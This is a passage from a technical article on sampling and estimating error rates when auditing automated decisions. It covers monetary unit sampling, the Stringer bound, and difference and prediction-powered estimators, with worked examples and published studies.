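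The difficult part is estimating the violation rate at each score. Engineers often train classifiers on data with a much higher share of violations than occurs in practice, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of a violation. Liu estimates the rates from past reviews, either by fitting a smooth curve or by grouping the scores into a few buckets. If the past reviews were also sampled with unequal probabilities, the estimate has to weight them accordingly. As with a small pilot, a bucket with no past violations would get no further reviews unless the auditor changes the bucket boundaries or sets a minimum sampling probability.

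The estimate also uses post-stratification. For each score, it divides the violations found by the number of videos actually reviewed, instead of the number expected from the design. The best design is then Neyman allocation, which samples most heavily where the violation rate is one half. When violations are rare, switching to Neyman allocation hardly changes the sample.

Post-stratification also helps when some reviews are late. Reviewers may examine the highest-scoring videos first so that the platform can remove violations quickly, which leaves mostly low-scoring videos unreviewed. Averaging the weighted findings over only the finished reviews could then give a biased result. Post-stratification removes this bias if, among videos with the same score, violations are no more likely than other videos to be unreviewed.

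Liu reports that the method more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%. A 30% reduction in width means about half the variance, roughly the same gain as doubling the number of reviews. The post does not include the data behind this result.

### Sampling by views and score at Pinterest

Pinterest samples in proportion to views times the classifier's score, without the square root. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that this increased the share of violations in the sample 6 to 11 times in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. A language model labels the sampled content, and people check some of its labels.

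The increase does not show that the estimates became more precise. In the running example, sampling in proportion to the chance of error also found eight times as many errors, without making the estimate more precise. If Pinterest's scores were accurate probabilities, sampling in proportion to views times score would give intervals no narrower than sampling in proportion to views alone.

Dobi and colleagues did obtain narrower intervals in a simulation with 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations. They kept the sample at 10,000 items and raised the score to different powers. Using the score itself made the interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score, and squaring it narrowed the interval by about another 15%. With the fourth power, 20% of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself and about 1.6 times as wide as with no score.

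These results are consistent with the square-root rule because the simulated score is not a probability. Under the simulation's distributions, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000, and a score of 0.8 to 72%. The second score is four times the first, but the square root of its violation rate is about 270 times as high. Sampling in proportion to this score therefore favours likely violations much less strongly than the square-root rule would. Whether an auditor should use a score directly, take its square root or square it depends on how the score relates to the actual chance of error.

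A classifier's scores can also become less informative over time. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores worse at separating violations from other content, the intervals became 27% wider in a moderate case and 63% wider in a severe one. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value in both cases because the weights still matched the sampling probabilities.

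## Monetary unit sampling in financial auditing

Financial auditors have sampled in proportion to impact since the early 1960s. Their method, monetary unit sampling, treats an account as a list of individual dollars instead of invoices or balances. The auditor draws dollars at random, each with the same chance, and examines the items they belong to. An item's chance of selection is therefore proportional to its recorded amount.

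### A plan for accounts with few errors

An auditor compares an item's book value, the amount the company recorded, with its audited value, the amount it should have recorded. The item is overstated if its book value is too high and understated if it is too low. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review by a panel of the US National Academies, distinguishes tests of how often staff break the accounting procedures from tests of how much money is misstated. Accountants knew about random sampling by 1933, but at first they apparently used it only for tests of procedures.

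In 1958, Kenneth Stringer, a partner at the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, began to study whether the firm could use statistical sampling more widely. He found that existing techniques did not meet all of its needs, so the firm hired Frederick Stephan, a sampling expert at Princeton University. In the talk *Using statistics in auditing* (1971), Stoker, a member of the firm, says that its lawyers, an outside statistician and five partners with no special mathematical training reviewed the plan over two years, while staff tested it in real audits. The firm adopted it in 1962, according to Tucker (1994), and Stringer presented it to statisticians in *Practical aspects of statistical sampling in auditing* (1963).

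The plan had to work for samples that contain few errors or none. If an auditor examines 100 items and finds no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from zero to zero, even though the sample doesn't prove that the whole account is correct.

The auditor could instead multiply the average audited value in the sample by the number of items in the account. This estimate does have a standard deviation, but it depends on whether the sample contains large or small items, so two auditors who found no errors would reach different conclusions about the same account. Stringer, as quoted by the panel, objected that "all samples which include no errors should result in identical evaluations".

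The plan also made the amount of testing less arbitrary. Stoker cites an exercise in which eight accountants from different firms decided how much to test at the same hypothetical company. For the inventory count, their answers ranged from 5% to 60% of the inventory's value.

### Selecting the dollars

The most common version of the method is systematic:

1. The auditor lists the items and keeps a running total of their book values, so that every dollar has a number.
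2. Dividing the total by the planned number of sampled dollars gives the sampling interval.
3. A computer picks a random dollar in the first interval and then takes one dollar every interval after it.
4. The auditor examines the whole item in which each selected dollar falls.

An item larger than the interval is certain to be selected. The auditor examines all such items separately and adds their errors to the result as a known amount, as with the large refunds in the earlier example.

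For every other selected item, the auditor records the taint, which is the error divided by the book value. If a $200 item is overstated by $50, its taint is 0.25, and each of its dollars counts as a quarter wrong. The panel illustrates this with an invented account of five items. The table adds the numbers of the dollars in each item.

| Item | Book value | Dollar numbers | Overstatement | Taint |
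|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 1–300 | $30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | $800 | 301–1,100 | $40 | 0.05 |
| 3 | $600 | 1,101–1,700 | $60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | $200 | 1,701–1,900 | $50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $100 | 1,901–2,000 | $100 | 1.00 |
| All | $2,000 | | $280 | |

The average taint of the five items is 0.30, but the average taint of the 2,000 dollars is 0.14, because 40% of the dollars are in item 2. Multiplying 0.14 by $2,000 gives the total error of $280. The auditor estimates the total error in the same way, by multiplying the average taint of the sampled dollars by the total book value. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for this design.

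Suppose the auditor samples two dollars, so the interval is $1,000. A random start at dollar 350 selects dollars 350 and 1,350, which belong to items 2 and 3. Their average taint is 0.075, and the estimated error is $150. A start at dollar 950 selects items 2 and 5 and gives an estimate of $1,050. Over all 1,000 possible starts, the estimates average exactly $280, but 70% of them are $200 or less. If the auditor sampled four dollars, the interval would be $500, and the auditor would examine items 2 and 3 whatever the random start.

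All five items are wrong, so both the error rate and the impact-weighted error rate are 100%, although only 14% of the money is misstated. The impact-weighted error rate equals the misstated share of the money only if every wrong item is misstated by its full amount. An auditor of automated payments has to decide which of these two measures to report, because a payment that is €1 too high and one that should never have been made are both wrong decisions.

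If errors recur at a distance that matches the sampling interval, systematic selection may pick far too many of them or almost none. Horgan (1998), in *A Comparison of Lahiri and Sieve Sampling with Traditional MUS Methods*, describes two alternatives. Cell sampling selects a separate random dollar in each interval. Sieve sampling draws a random number between zero and the interval for every item, and selects the item if its book value is at least that number. This is Poisson sampling with the book value as the size measure, so the number of items selected varies. When Horgan simulated 1,000 samples with a target of 100 items from an account with 3,711 customers, sieve sampling selected between 74 and 125 items and cell sampling between 96 and 100.

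### The Stringer bound

Financial auditors usually want to know how large the total error could plausibly be. If the upper limit is below the materiality threshold, they can accept the account. The Stringer bound gives such a limit for overstatements.

The calculation starts with the share of wrong dollars. Suppose *j* of *n* sampled dollars are wrong. The 95% upper limit *p*ⱼ is the share of wrong dollars in the account at which a sample would contain *j* or fewer of them only 5% of the time:

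Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⱼ^*i* (1 − *p*ⱼ)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed over *i* from 0 to *j*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* dollars from *n*. If the sample contains *m* overstated dollars, the auditor sorts their taints from the largest, *t*₁, to the smallest, *t*ₘ. With *B* for the total book value, the bound is

*B* × [ *p*₀ + Σ (*p*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ₋₁) *t*ⱼ ], summed over *j* from 1 to *m*

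For 100 sampled dollars with no errors, the first equation reduces to (1 − *p*₀)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p*₀ is 2.95%. The limits for one and two wrong dollars are 4.66% and 6.16%.

| Errors in a sample of 100 dollars | Calculation | Bound, as a share of book value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95% | 3.0% |
| One item overstated by half | 2.95% + 0.5 × 1.71% | 3.8% |
| One item overstated in full | 2.95% + 1 × 1.71% | 4.7% |
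| One overstated by half and one by a fifth | 2.95% + 0.5 × 1.71% + 0.2 × 1.50% | 4.1% |

Every error-free sample of 100 dollars gives the same bound, as Stringer wanted. For a $1 million account, that bound is $29,500. Stoker gives $10,000 as an example of an immaterial error on a balance sheet of that size. To bring the bound below $10,000, the auditor would need to sample 299 dollars and find no errors.

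The bound assumes that no item is overstated by more than its book value, so every taint lies between 0 and 1. The term *p*₀ makes the most cautious allowance for undiscovered errors by treating up to 2.95% of the dollars as entirely wrong, even if errors in such accounts are usually small.

The formula is a rule of thumb, and the panel found no satisfactory explanation of it in the auditing literature. In *Modified Stringer bounds*, Pap and van Zuijlen (2000) report a proof that in large samples the actual confidence is at least the stated level, if that level is 50% or more. They also mention a case in which the actual confidence is below the stated level, so the guarantee does not hold for every sample size and confidence level.

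They favour a simpler method called "my dollar right or wrong". For each sampled dollar, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The dollar counts as wrong if the number is no larger than the taint, and the auditor uses *p*ⱼ for the resulting count. A dollar from an item overstated by half therefore has a 50% chance of counting as wrong. If it is the only error in a sample of 100, the bound is either 2.95% or 4.66%, and these average to the Stringer bound of 3.8%. If the dollars are drawn independently, the method has at least the stated confidence at every sample size. But two auditors with identical findings may report different bounds, which could be hard to defend to an audited organisation.

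### Tests on real accounts

Errors are rare in many accounts, but not all. Johnson, Leitch and Neter examined 55 audits of receivables (money that customers owe) and 26 audits of inventory, all from one large accounting firm. The panel reports that the median share of items with errors was 2.4% for receivables and 15.4% for inventory. These figures probably overstate the usual rates, because the audits were chosen for having many errors. Large items were wrong more often than small ones, so a sampled dollar was more likely than a sampled item to reveal an error.

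At the median error rate for receivables, a simple random sample of 100 items would contain no errors about 9% of the time. Errors in receivables were mostly overstatements, often of the full amount, for instance because nobody had recorded a customer's payment. Inventory errors were overstatements and understatements about equally often.

John Neter and James Loebbecke tested the usual estimators in the 1970s. They built four test accounts from real audit data, varied the share of items with errors from 0.5% to 30%, and drew 600 samples of 100 items from each version. In one method, they multiplied the average error in the sample by the number of items and added a normal-theory confidence interval. These intervals should have contained the true value 95.4% of the time. At an error rate of 0.5%, they contained it only 21% to 31% of the time, partly because most such samples contain no errors.

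Selecting dollars instead of items did not solve the problem alone. In one account with an error rate of 0.5%, the normal-theory interval from a dollar sample contained the true value only 17.5% of the time. Projecting the average audited value instead was far too imprecise, with a typical error of 18% to 36% of the account's value. When a sample has few errors, the benefit of Stringer's plan therefore comes from its bound, while selecting dollars directs the reviews towards large items.

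The true error also exceeds the upper end of normal-theory intervals too often, which is the failure that matters most to an auditor. With a 95% interval, this should happen in 2.5% of samples. The table shows how often it happened when Frost and Tamura simulated accounts with only overstatements.

| Items in the sample | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 4% | Error rate of 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
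| 100 | 48.5% | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 400 | 21.9% | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| 800 | 14.4% | 7.0% | 4.5% |

The Stringer bound, by contrast, tends to be too high. Horgan simulated it on two real accounts of customer debts, with errors modelled on those that auditors had found there. The 95% bound exceeded the true error in about 99% of samples, and it averaged roughly three times the true error in one account and nearly four times in the other. Such a high bound can lead an auditor to reject an acceptable account, and the client then pays for more testing or needless corrections.

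Statisticians have proposed many tighter bounds. The moment bound, which the accounting firm Arthur Andersen adopted, approximates the distribution of the average taint with a gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve. In Horgan's first account, the moment bound averaged about 3.4 times the true error, compared with 3.9 times for Stringer's bound, and still covered the true error in about 98% of samples.

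Bayesian bounds can be much lower because they use the auditor's prior expectations. With one set of assumptions the panel illustrates, a sample of 100 correct dollars gives a bound of 1.2% instead of 3.0%. Most of the difference comes from assuming that wrong items are overstated by 40% on average. An auditor with good records of similar accounts may be able to justify that assumption, but it would be a poor one for a system whose errors are usually all or nothing.

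*Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, by Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, uses empirical likelihood, which makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. The method reweights the sampled items until they are consistent with a proposed total error, then measures how far the new weights are from equal. The bound is the largest total error for which the weights stay close enough to equal.

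In one simulation, 2% of items had taints between 0.1 and 0.3, and each sample contained 100 items. The empirical likelihood bound covered the true error 98.3% of the time and was on average less than a third of the Stringer bound. In another simulation, a tenth of the wrong items were overstated in full and the rest had smaller, skewed taints. The empirical likelihood bound's coverage fell to 85.7%, well below the intended 95%.

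Berger and colleagues conclude that their bounds respect the confidence level, but this claim is too strong for small samples with rare, large errors. Their method also cannot give a bound for a sample without errors, the case Stringer designed his bound to handle, and they left such samples out of the comparison. At an error rate of 2% and 100 reviews, this excluded about 13% of the samples.

### Sampling in auditing standards

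Monetary unit sampling spread widely, and Horgan cites a 1988 study that found all twelve national accounting firms in the United States used it to some degree. But the American standards of the early 1980s did not require statistical sampling.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2315* is the current sampling standard for audits of listed companies in the United States. It defines sampling risk as the possibility that testing a sample leads an auditor to a different conclusion than applying the same test to every item would. Nonsampling risk covers all other uncertainty, such as the chance that an auditor overlooks an error in an item they examined. A larger sample reduces only sampling risk.

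### Decisions recorded at zero

Because automated payments resemble financial accounts, an office can sample them in a similar way. It can number the euros that its system paid out, select every 40,000th euro and review the claims that contain the selected euros. Government auditors already use related methods. According to the panel, the inspector general of the US health department samples items in the cost reports that states submit under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

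Monetary unit sampling can never select a claim that the system refused, because the recorded payment is zero and the claim therefore contains no euros to sample. Financial auditors examine items with a zero balance separately for this reason. In a benefits system, however, such items may be a large share of all decisions, and they include every claim that was wrongly refused.

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims for €500 each. It pays 8,000 in full, €4 million in total, and refuses 2,000. If 10% of the refusals are wrong, the office has withheld €100,000 from people entitled to it. An auditor who samples 100 of the euros paid and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that overpayments are below 3.0%, or €118,000. That statement may be correct, but the auditor would have reached the same result if every refusal had been wrong.

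The simplest remedy is to make refusals a separate stratum. A simple random sample of 100 refusals would contain about ten wrong ones and give an estimate of the €100,000 with a standard error of about €29,000. If the claims differ in size, the auditor can select refusals with probability proportional to the amount claimed, which the office knows before the review.

Neither remedy covers claims missing from the records. Stoker points out that no sample of recorded sales can reveal a sale that nobody recorded, so an auditor who suspects missing sales has to start from an independent source, such as shipping records. In a benefits office, the auditor could trace a sample from the log of incoming applications to the decisions. The same check can reveal posts or payments that never reached the automated system.

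### Underpayments

Understated items can be selected, but their chance of selection is too small relative to the possible error. Suppose the office pays €100 on a claim when the claimant was entitled to €900. The taint is (100 − 900)/100, or −8, whereas an overpayment cannot have a taint above 1. With an interval of €40,000, finding this one claim lowers the estimated net overpayment by €320,000. The estimate is still unbiased, but a few severe underpayments can make it extremely variable.

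The usual Stringer bound does not allow negative taints. Some auditors use a variant, the Stringer offset bound, which calculates the bound from the overstatements and then subtracts the average understatement in the sample. This subtraction ignores sampling error. When Berger and colleagues simulated samples of 500 from an account with 2% of items overstated and 10% understated, the variant covered the true net error 68% of the time, while their own bound covered it 96% of the time.

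A better remedy is a size measure that is at least as large as any possible error. If the claimant asked for €900 and cannot be entitled to more, the €800 underpayment is 8/9 of the amount claimed. With €5 million in claims and 100 sampled euros, the sampling interval is €50,000, and this finding adds about €44,000 to the estimated underpayments. If claimants may be entitled to more than they claim, the auditor can use the legal maximum instead.

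The auditor can then calculate separate Stringer bounds for overpayments and underpayments, using the same size measure for both. Separate bounds also avoid a misleading net figure. Overstatements and understatements can cancel out on a company's balance sheet, but overpaying one claimant does not compensate another who was underpaid.

The purpose of the audit also determines which end of the interval matters. A company's auditor worries about missing a large overstatement and wants a reliable upper bound. The panel notes that a tax authority estimating how much an audited firm owes needs a lower bound, to avoid charging too much. A benefits office that uses a sample to recover overpayments from a care provider also needs a lower bound, because using the estimate itself would charge the provider too much in many samples, even if the estimate is unbiased.

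### Harms without a price

Many automated decisions have no recorded amount. For a removed post, the auditor can use its expected views instead, but it is much less clear how to compare a removed post with a closed account or an ignored threat. The auditor could assign points to each type of decision, but the impact-weighted error rate would then depend on someone's judgement of how much each harm matters.

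The auditor can limit the effect of this judgement by separating the points used to draw the sample from those used to calculate the result. Suppose a platform gives a closed account 50 points and a removed comment one point, and the auditor samples in proportion to these points. A critic who thinks a closed account should count for only ten can recalculate the points-weighted error rate from the same reviews, keeping the inclusion probabilities and changing only the points in the numerator and denominator. The new estimate will usually be less precise, because its points no longer match those used for the draw. If people cannot agree on any scale, the auditor can still report a plain error rate for each type of decision.

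## Using the audited system's own scores in the estimate

An auditor can use the system's scores to choose which decisions to review and to predict errors among the decisions that nobody reviews. The two uses are independent. An auditor can draw a uniform sample and still include the predictions in the estimate, or use the scores to draw the sample and leave the predictions out.

### The difference estimator

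Let *m*ᵢ be the predicted chance that decision *i* is wrong, for example the share of wrong decisions that earlier audits found at the same score. The sum of all the predictions estimates the number of errors without any reviews, but it is only as good as the predictions. The difference estimator uses the sample to correct it:

*T̂*_D = Σ *m*ᵢ + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum runs over all decisions and the second over the sample. For a decision with a 5% predicted chance of being wrong, the prediction mistake, *y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ, is 0.95 if the decision is wrong and −0.05 if it is right.

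Suppose the predictions in the running example equal the true error rates of the three bands and add up to 1,200 errors. A simple random sample of 1,000 contains 894 low-band, 90 middle-band and 16 high-band decisions, and reviewers find 15 errors. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 1,500 errors, or 1.5%. But the predictions for these 1,000 decisions add up to 13.77 errors, so the sample contains only 1.23 more than predicted. With a design weight of 100, the difference estimate is 1,200 + 100 × 1.23 = 1,323 errors, or 1.32%.

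The predictions thus correct for the six or so extra high-band decisions in the sample, the kind of imbalance that led Royall to object to design-based estimates. Among samples with 16 high-band decisions, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate averages about 1.4%, while the difference estimate averages 1.2% if the predictions are right.

The proof that the estimator is unbiased does not require good predictions. Since decision *i* enters the sample with probability πᵢ,

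E(*T̂*_D) = Σ *m*ᵢ + Σ πᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/πᵢ = Σ *m*ᵢ + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ) = *T*

The predictions cancel, whatever their values. Fogliato and colleagues give the same short proof. It requires the four conditions for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and a fifth, that the auditor fixes every *m*ᵢ before the draw.

Suppose someone swapped the predictions for the low and high bands, giving 30% to the 90,000 safest decisions and 0.5% to the 1,000 riskiest. The predictions would then add up to 27,455 errors, but the correction from the sample would average −26,255, so the estimate would average 1,200 errors. The estimate would be less precise, with a standard error of 0.46 percentage points under simple random sampling, compared with 0.33 for the correct predictions.

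Financial auditors use the same formula when they treat an item's book value as a prediction of its audited value. They add up all the book values and correct the total by the weighted differences they find in the sample.

### Fitting the predictions to the reviews

Predictions from an old audit or an uncalibrated classifier may be systematically too high or too low. The generalised regression estimator, covered in the textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman, uses the new reviews to adjust them. The auditor fits a regression of the findings on the scores, weighting each reviewed decision by its design weight, and uses the fitted values as *m*ᵢ in the formula above.

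Some familiar estimators are special cases. A regression with only an overall average gives the Hájek estimator, and one with a separate average for each band gives the post-stratified estimate that Google uses for YouTube.

A simple version multiplies all the predictions by one number, λ, so that λ = 0 ignores them and λ = 1 uses them in full. Suppose a classifier overstates every chance of error threefold, predicting 1.5%, 15% and 90% for the three bands. With a simple random sample, using these predictions in full makes the variance 25% higher than ignoring them. Setting λ = 1/3 corrects the predictions and makes the variance 8.5% lower than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data and reports that the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than with λ = 0 or λ = 1.

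Without this adjustment, poor predictions can make the estimate worse, as the threefold overstatement shows. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as "merely failing to improve efficiency", which is too favourable to the unadjusted method.

A regression fitted to the sample breaks the fifth condition, because its predictions depend on which decisions the auditor drew. If the regression has only a few coefficients, the resulting bias is small and vanishes in large samples, as with the ratio estimator. A flexible machine-learning model can cause a much larger bias. Suppose it memorises the 12 errors in a sample of 1,000 and predicts no error anywhere else. Its predictions are all correct in the sample, so the correction is zero, and the estimate is 12 errors in 100,000 decisions, or 0.012% instead of 1.2%.

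Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid this by dividing the reviewed cases into groups. They predict the errors in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so no case's own review affects its prediction. Koomullil (2026), in *Counting Under Disagreement*, states when a method of this kind is exactly unbiased. The auditor must use Poisson sampling and assign every decision in the frame to a group, whether or not it was sampled, without looking at which were drawn. With a fixed number of reviews, the result is only approximately unbiased, because the number of reviews in the other groups determines how many are left for the remaining group.

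### The same estimator in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers know the difference estimator as prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the name in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They call the correction a "rectifier" and acknowledge that, for an average, their method is the difference estimator from survey sampling. They extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning model.

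They mainly treat the cases as random draws from a wider population, so their confidence interval for an average includes a second term for chance variation in which cases arose. An auditor who wants the error rate of one month's actual decisions can leave that term out.

Prediction-powered inference usually assumes that every case has the same chance of review. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, keep the estimator but give cases a higher chance of review when the model is uncertain about them. If the chances are equal, their method reduces to prediction-powered inference.

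### Which decisions to review when the estimate uses predictions

Under Poisson sampling, the difference estimator has the variance

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²(1/πᵢ − 1)

It has the same form as the Horvitz–Thompson variance, with the prediction mistake in place of the error. If the true chance of error is *p*ᵢ, the squared mistake averages *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + (*p*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)². The first part is the unavoidable uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, and the second comes from a wrong prediction. Minimising the expected variance for a given number of reviews, as before, gives

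πᵢ proportional to √[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + (*p*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)²]

The auditor should therefore sample each decision in proportion to the typical size of its prediction mistake. For an impact-weighted rate, the auditor also multiplies that size by the stake *x*ᵢ.

If the auditor makes no predictions, every *m*ᵢ is zero and the expression reduces to √*p*ᵢ, the square-root rule. If the predictions are accurate, it becomes √[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)], which is largest when *p*ᵢ is one half. The table compares inclusion probabilities under the two rules, relative to that of a decision with a 1% chance of being wrong.

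| Chance that the decision is wrong | Estimate ignores predictions | Estimate uses accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1 |

The plain estimator counts an error only if a reviewer finds it, so a decision that is 99% likely to be wrong is among the most important to review. The difference estimator already includes 0.99 of an error for that decision, based on the prediction, so reviewing it is no more useful than reviewing a decision that is 99% likely to be right.

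Zrnic and Candès derive the same optimum but depart from it for yes-or-no outcomes. They use the more likely outcome as the prediction, so *m*ᵢ is 0 or 1, and sample in proportion to the smaller of *p*ᵢ and 1 − *p*ᵢ, although their formula gives the square root of that number. They justify sampling by the size of the mistake with an ideal case in which each outcome is already known. In that case, the square root of the squared mistake is the size of the mistake. An auditor who knows only the chance of a mistake needs to sample in proportion to the square root of that chance.

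The difference matters for rare errors. No band in the running example has an error rate above 50%, so the more likely outcome is always "correct" and every prediction is zero. The estimator is then the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and the sampling probabilities are proportional to the chance of error. As shown earlier, this rule is no more precise than uniform sampling, with a standard error of 0.345 percentage points. In practice, Zrnic and Candès also blend their probabilities with uniform ones. An equal blend lowers the standard error to 0.286 points, close to the 0.280 of the square-root rule.

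### How much each use gains when errors are rare

In the running example, choosing carefully which decisions to review reduces the standard error of the estimated plain error rate much more than adding predictions to the estimate does. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 1,000 reviews, assuming the predictions for each band are accurate. The first row uses simple random sampling, and the second uses Poisson sampling with the best probabilities for each estimator.

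| Choice of reviews | Estimate ignores predictions | Estimate uses predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores scores | 0.343 | 0.328 |
| Uses scores | 0.280 | 0.275 |

Adding perfectly calibrated predictions to a simple random sample reduces the variance by only about 8.5%. Using the scores to choose which cases to review reduces it by 33%, and doing both reduces it by 35%.

The predictions help so little because even a perfect error rate for each band leaves the individual outcomes uncertain. A decision in the high band has a predicted value of 0.3, but its actual value is 0 or 1. With calibrated predictions and equal sampling, the variance of the estimate falls by the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. To halve it in this example, a score would have to place all 1,200 errors in a group of 2,400 decisions and predict none among the other 97,600.

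When the outcome is common, using predictions in the estimate can help more than using them to choose which cases to sample. Suppose half of all cases have a 10% chance of being violations and the other half have a 90% chance. Using accurate predictions in the estimate cuts the variance of the estimated share of violations by 64%. Sampling one half more heavily does not help, because the two halves are equally uncertain.

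Predictions also add little if the auditor has already used the scores to form strata. Suppose every decision in a stratum has the same prediction *m*ₕ. With a fixed number of reviews in the stratum, the difference estimate of its errors is

*N*ₕ*m*ₕ + *N*ₕ(*p̂*ₕ − *m*ₕ) = *N*ₕ*p̂*ₕ

A prediction that is the same for every decision in a stratum cancels exactly and leaves the stratified estimate, so predictions can improve on stratification only if they distinguish between decisions within a stratum. In image-recognition tests by Fogliato and colleagues, the difference estimator improved considerably on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for some tasks under simple random sampling, but the two performed about the same under stratified sampling. In preliminary tests, generalised regression estimators gave results comparable to those of the difference estimator.

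Koomullil measured the same effect on records of American grants. Foundations and charities describe the purpose of each grant in a short text, and the study estimates how much of the money they gave to universities was for research. Three language models and a rule-based program classified all 121,070 distinct texts, which cover grants worth $126.4 billion. People read only 651 of the texts. To choose them, Koomullil divided the texts into six strata by how the three language models had voted, then sampled within each stratum in proportion to dollar value, always including those with the largest values.

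Adding a calibrated prediction to the estimate narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%, because the strata already contained most of the information. With a simple random sample of texts, the same prediction would have reduced the variance by a factor of seven. That factor is much larger than in the running example, probably because the texts differ enormously in value and a simple random sample ignores those differences. For example, the single word "Education" is the stated purpose of grants worth $13.9 billion.

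Better selection helped when Koomullil simulated audits using texts that people had already read. A first batch of reviews trained the predictor, and the computer then chose more texts in proportion to their dollar value times the expected size of the prediction mistake. With 100 texts reviewed, including the first batch, the typical error of the estimate was 42% lower than when sampling by dollar value alone. Sampling by dollar value alone would need about three times as many reviews to be as accurate.

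This gain depends on how the predictor is fitted. It almost disappeared when the fitting method kept the predictions very close to an average, and an uncalibrated predictor gave worse estimates than sampling by dollar value. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) and *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also report that poor uncertainty scores can make active inference unreliable.

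### Updating the predictions during the audit

An auditor who reviews cases one at a time can improve the predictions along the way. The sequential version of active inference goes through the cases in a fixed order and either reviews each one or skips it permanently. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the next case from all the unreviewed cases.

Their estimator estimates the total at every step and averages these estimates at the end. Each step's estimate adds the errors already found, the predicted errors among the remaining cases, and the prediction mistake on the newly reviewed case divided by that case's chance of being chosen at that step.

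Suppose an auditor has reviewed 10 of 100 cases and found two errors, and a model predicts nine more among the other 90. The model gives the next case a 30% chance of error, and the computer had a 2% chance of selecting it. This step's estimate is 2 + 9 + 0.7/0.02 = 46 errors if the decision is wrong, and 2 + 9 − 0.3/0.02 = −4 if it is right. A single step's estimate is therefore very noisy, but the average over all steps is unbiased for any number of reviews. The auditor may update the model after every finding, as long as each step's predictions and selection probabilities depend only on earlier findings.

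Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets. It was more precise than the fixed-order method in the vast majority of settings, but did not consistently beat simpler methods, including uniform sampling with predictions. The final estimate gives every step the same weight, so the first steps, when the model may still predict poorly, count as much as the last. When errors are rare, the model may also learn slowly because most reviewed decisions contain no error. Updating the predictions is therefore worth testing on past audits before use, with a uniform sample and fixed predictions as a sensible baseline.

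### When a system predicts its own errors

The difference estimator can use a system's own scores to measure its errors without bias, because the reviews correct the total. A system that is wrong about a case may also be wrong about its chance of being wrong, and this misplaced confidence makes the estimate less precise.

In Koomullil's study, uncorrected estimates of the research grants total from eight predictors ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the same 651 reviews, the eight estimates were within $0.4 billion of each other. The choice of human reviewer then mattered much more than the choice of predictor. Using a different reviewer's readings as the reference changed the estimated total by up to $3.93 billion, or 2.7 times the width of the sampling interval. The assumption that reviews are correct therefore still matters, however carefully the auditor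 handles the predictions.

An organisation could also manipulate the estimate by changing its scores once it knows which decisions are in the sample. If it raised the predictions only for the sampled decisions, the correction would become too negative and the estimated error rate would fall. The auditor should therefore obtain a complete copy of the scores before drawing the sample.

Even predictions made honestly need enough reviews to correct them. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) assessed bc2, a program they developed to remove references to race from police reports. California requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report redacted in this way. A language model checked bc2's output on 4,879 police reports for references the program had missed. Because the model might miss the same references, a person also reviewed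 a random sample. The researchers used these reviews to correct the model's results, with a method closely related to the difference estimator.

| Length of the narrative | Reports | Planned reviews | Inclusion probability | Actual reviews | Design weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 250 words | 2,081 | 80 | 0.0384 | 78 | 26 |
| 250 words or more | 2,798 | 20 | 0.00715 | 25 | 140 |
| All | 4,879 | 100 | | 103 | |

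The computer drew each report independently, so the person reviewed 103 reports instead of the planned 100. Walia and colleagues report that 3.3% of the redacted narratives still contained information that the law requires prosecutors' offices to remove, and that 6.7% contained something the program was meant to remove, including locations.

These two rates are uncertain, and the published table gives no confidence intervals. They cover 1,067 reports with long narratives, but 78 of the 103 reviewed reports had short ones. At the stated inclusion probability, only about eight of the reviewed reports would be among the 1,067 on average. Each disagreement between the person and the checker on a long narrative also counts as 140 reports, or 5% of all those with long narratives, which is more than the reported rate of 3.3%.

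If the checker were wrong about 3% of the long narratives, a sample of 25 of them would contain none of its mistakes about 47% of the time. The method can therefore be unbiased over repeated samples and still miss a shared blind spot in a particular audit. Shifting more reviews to the long narratives would have been the obvious improvement, but the plan favoured short ones for practical reasons.

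### Correcting predictions with old reviews

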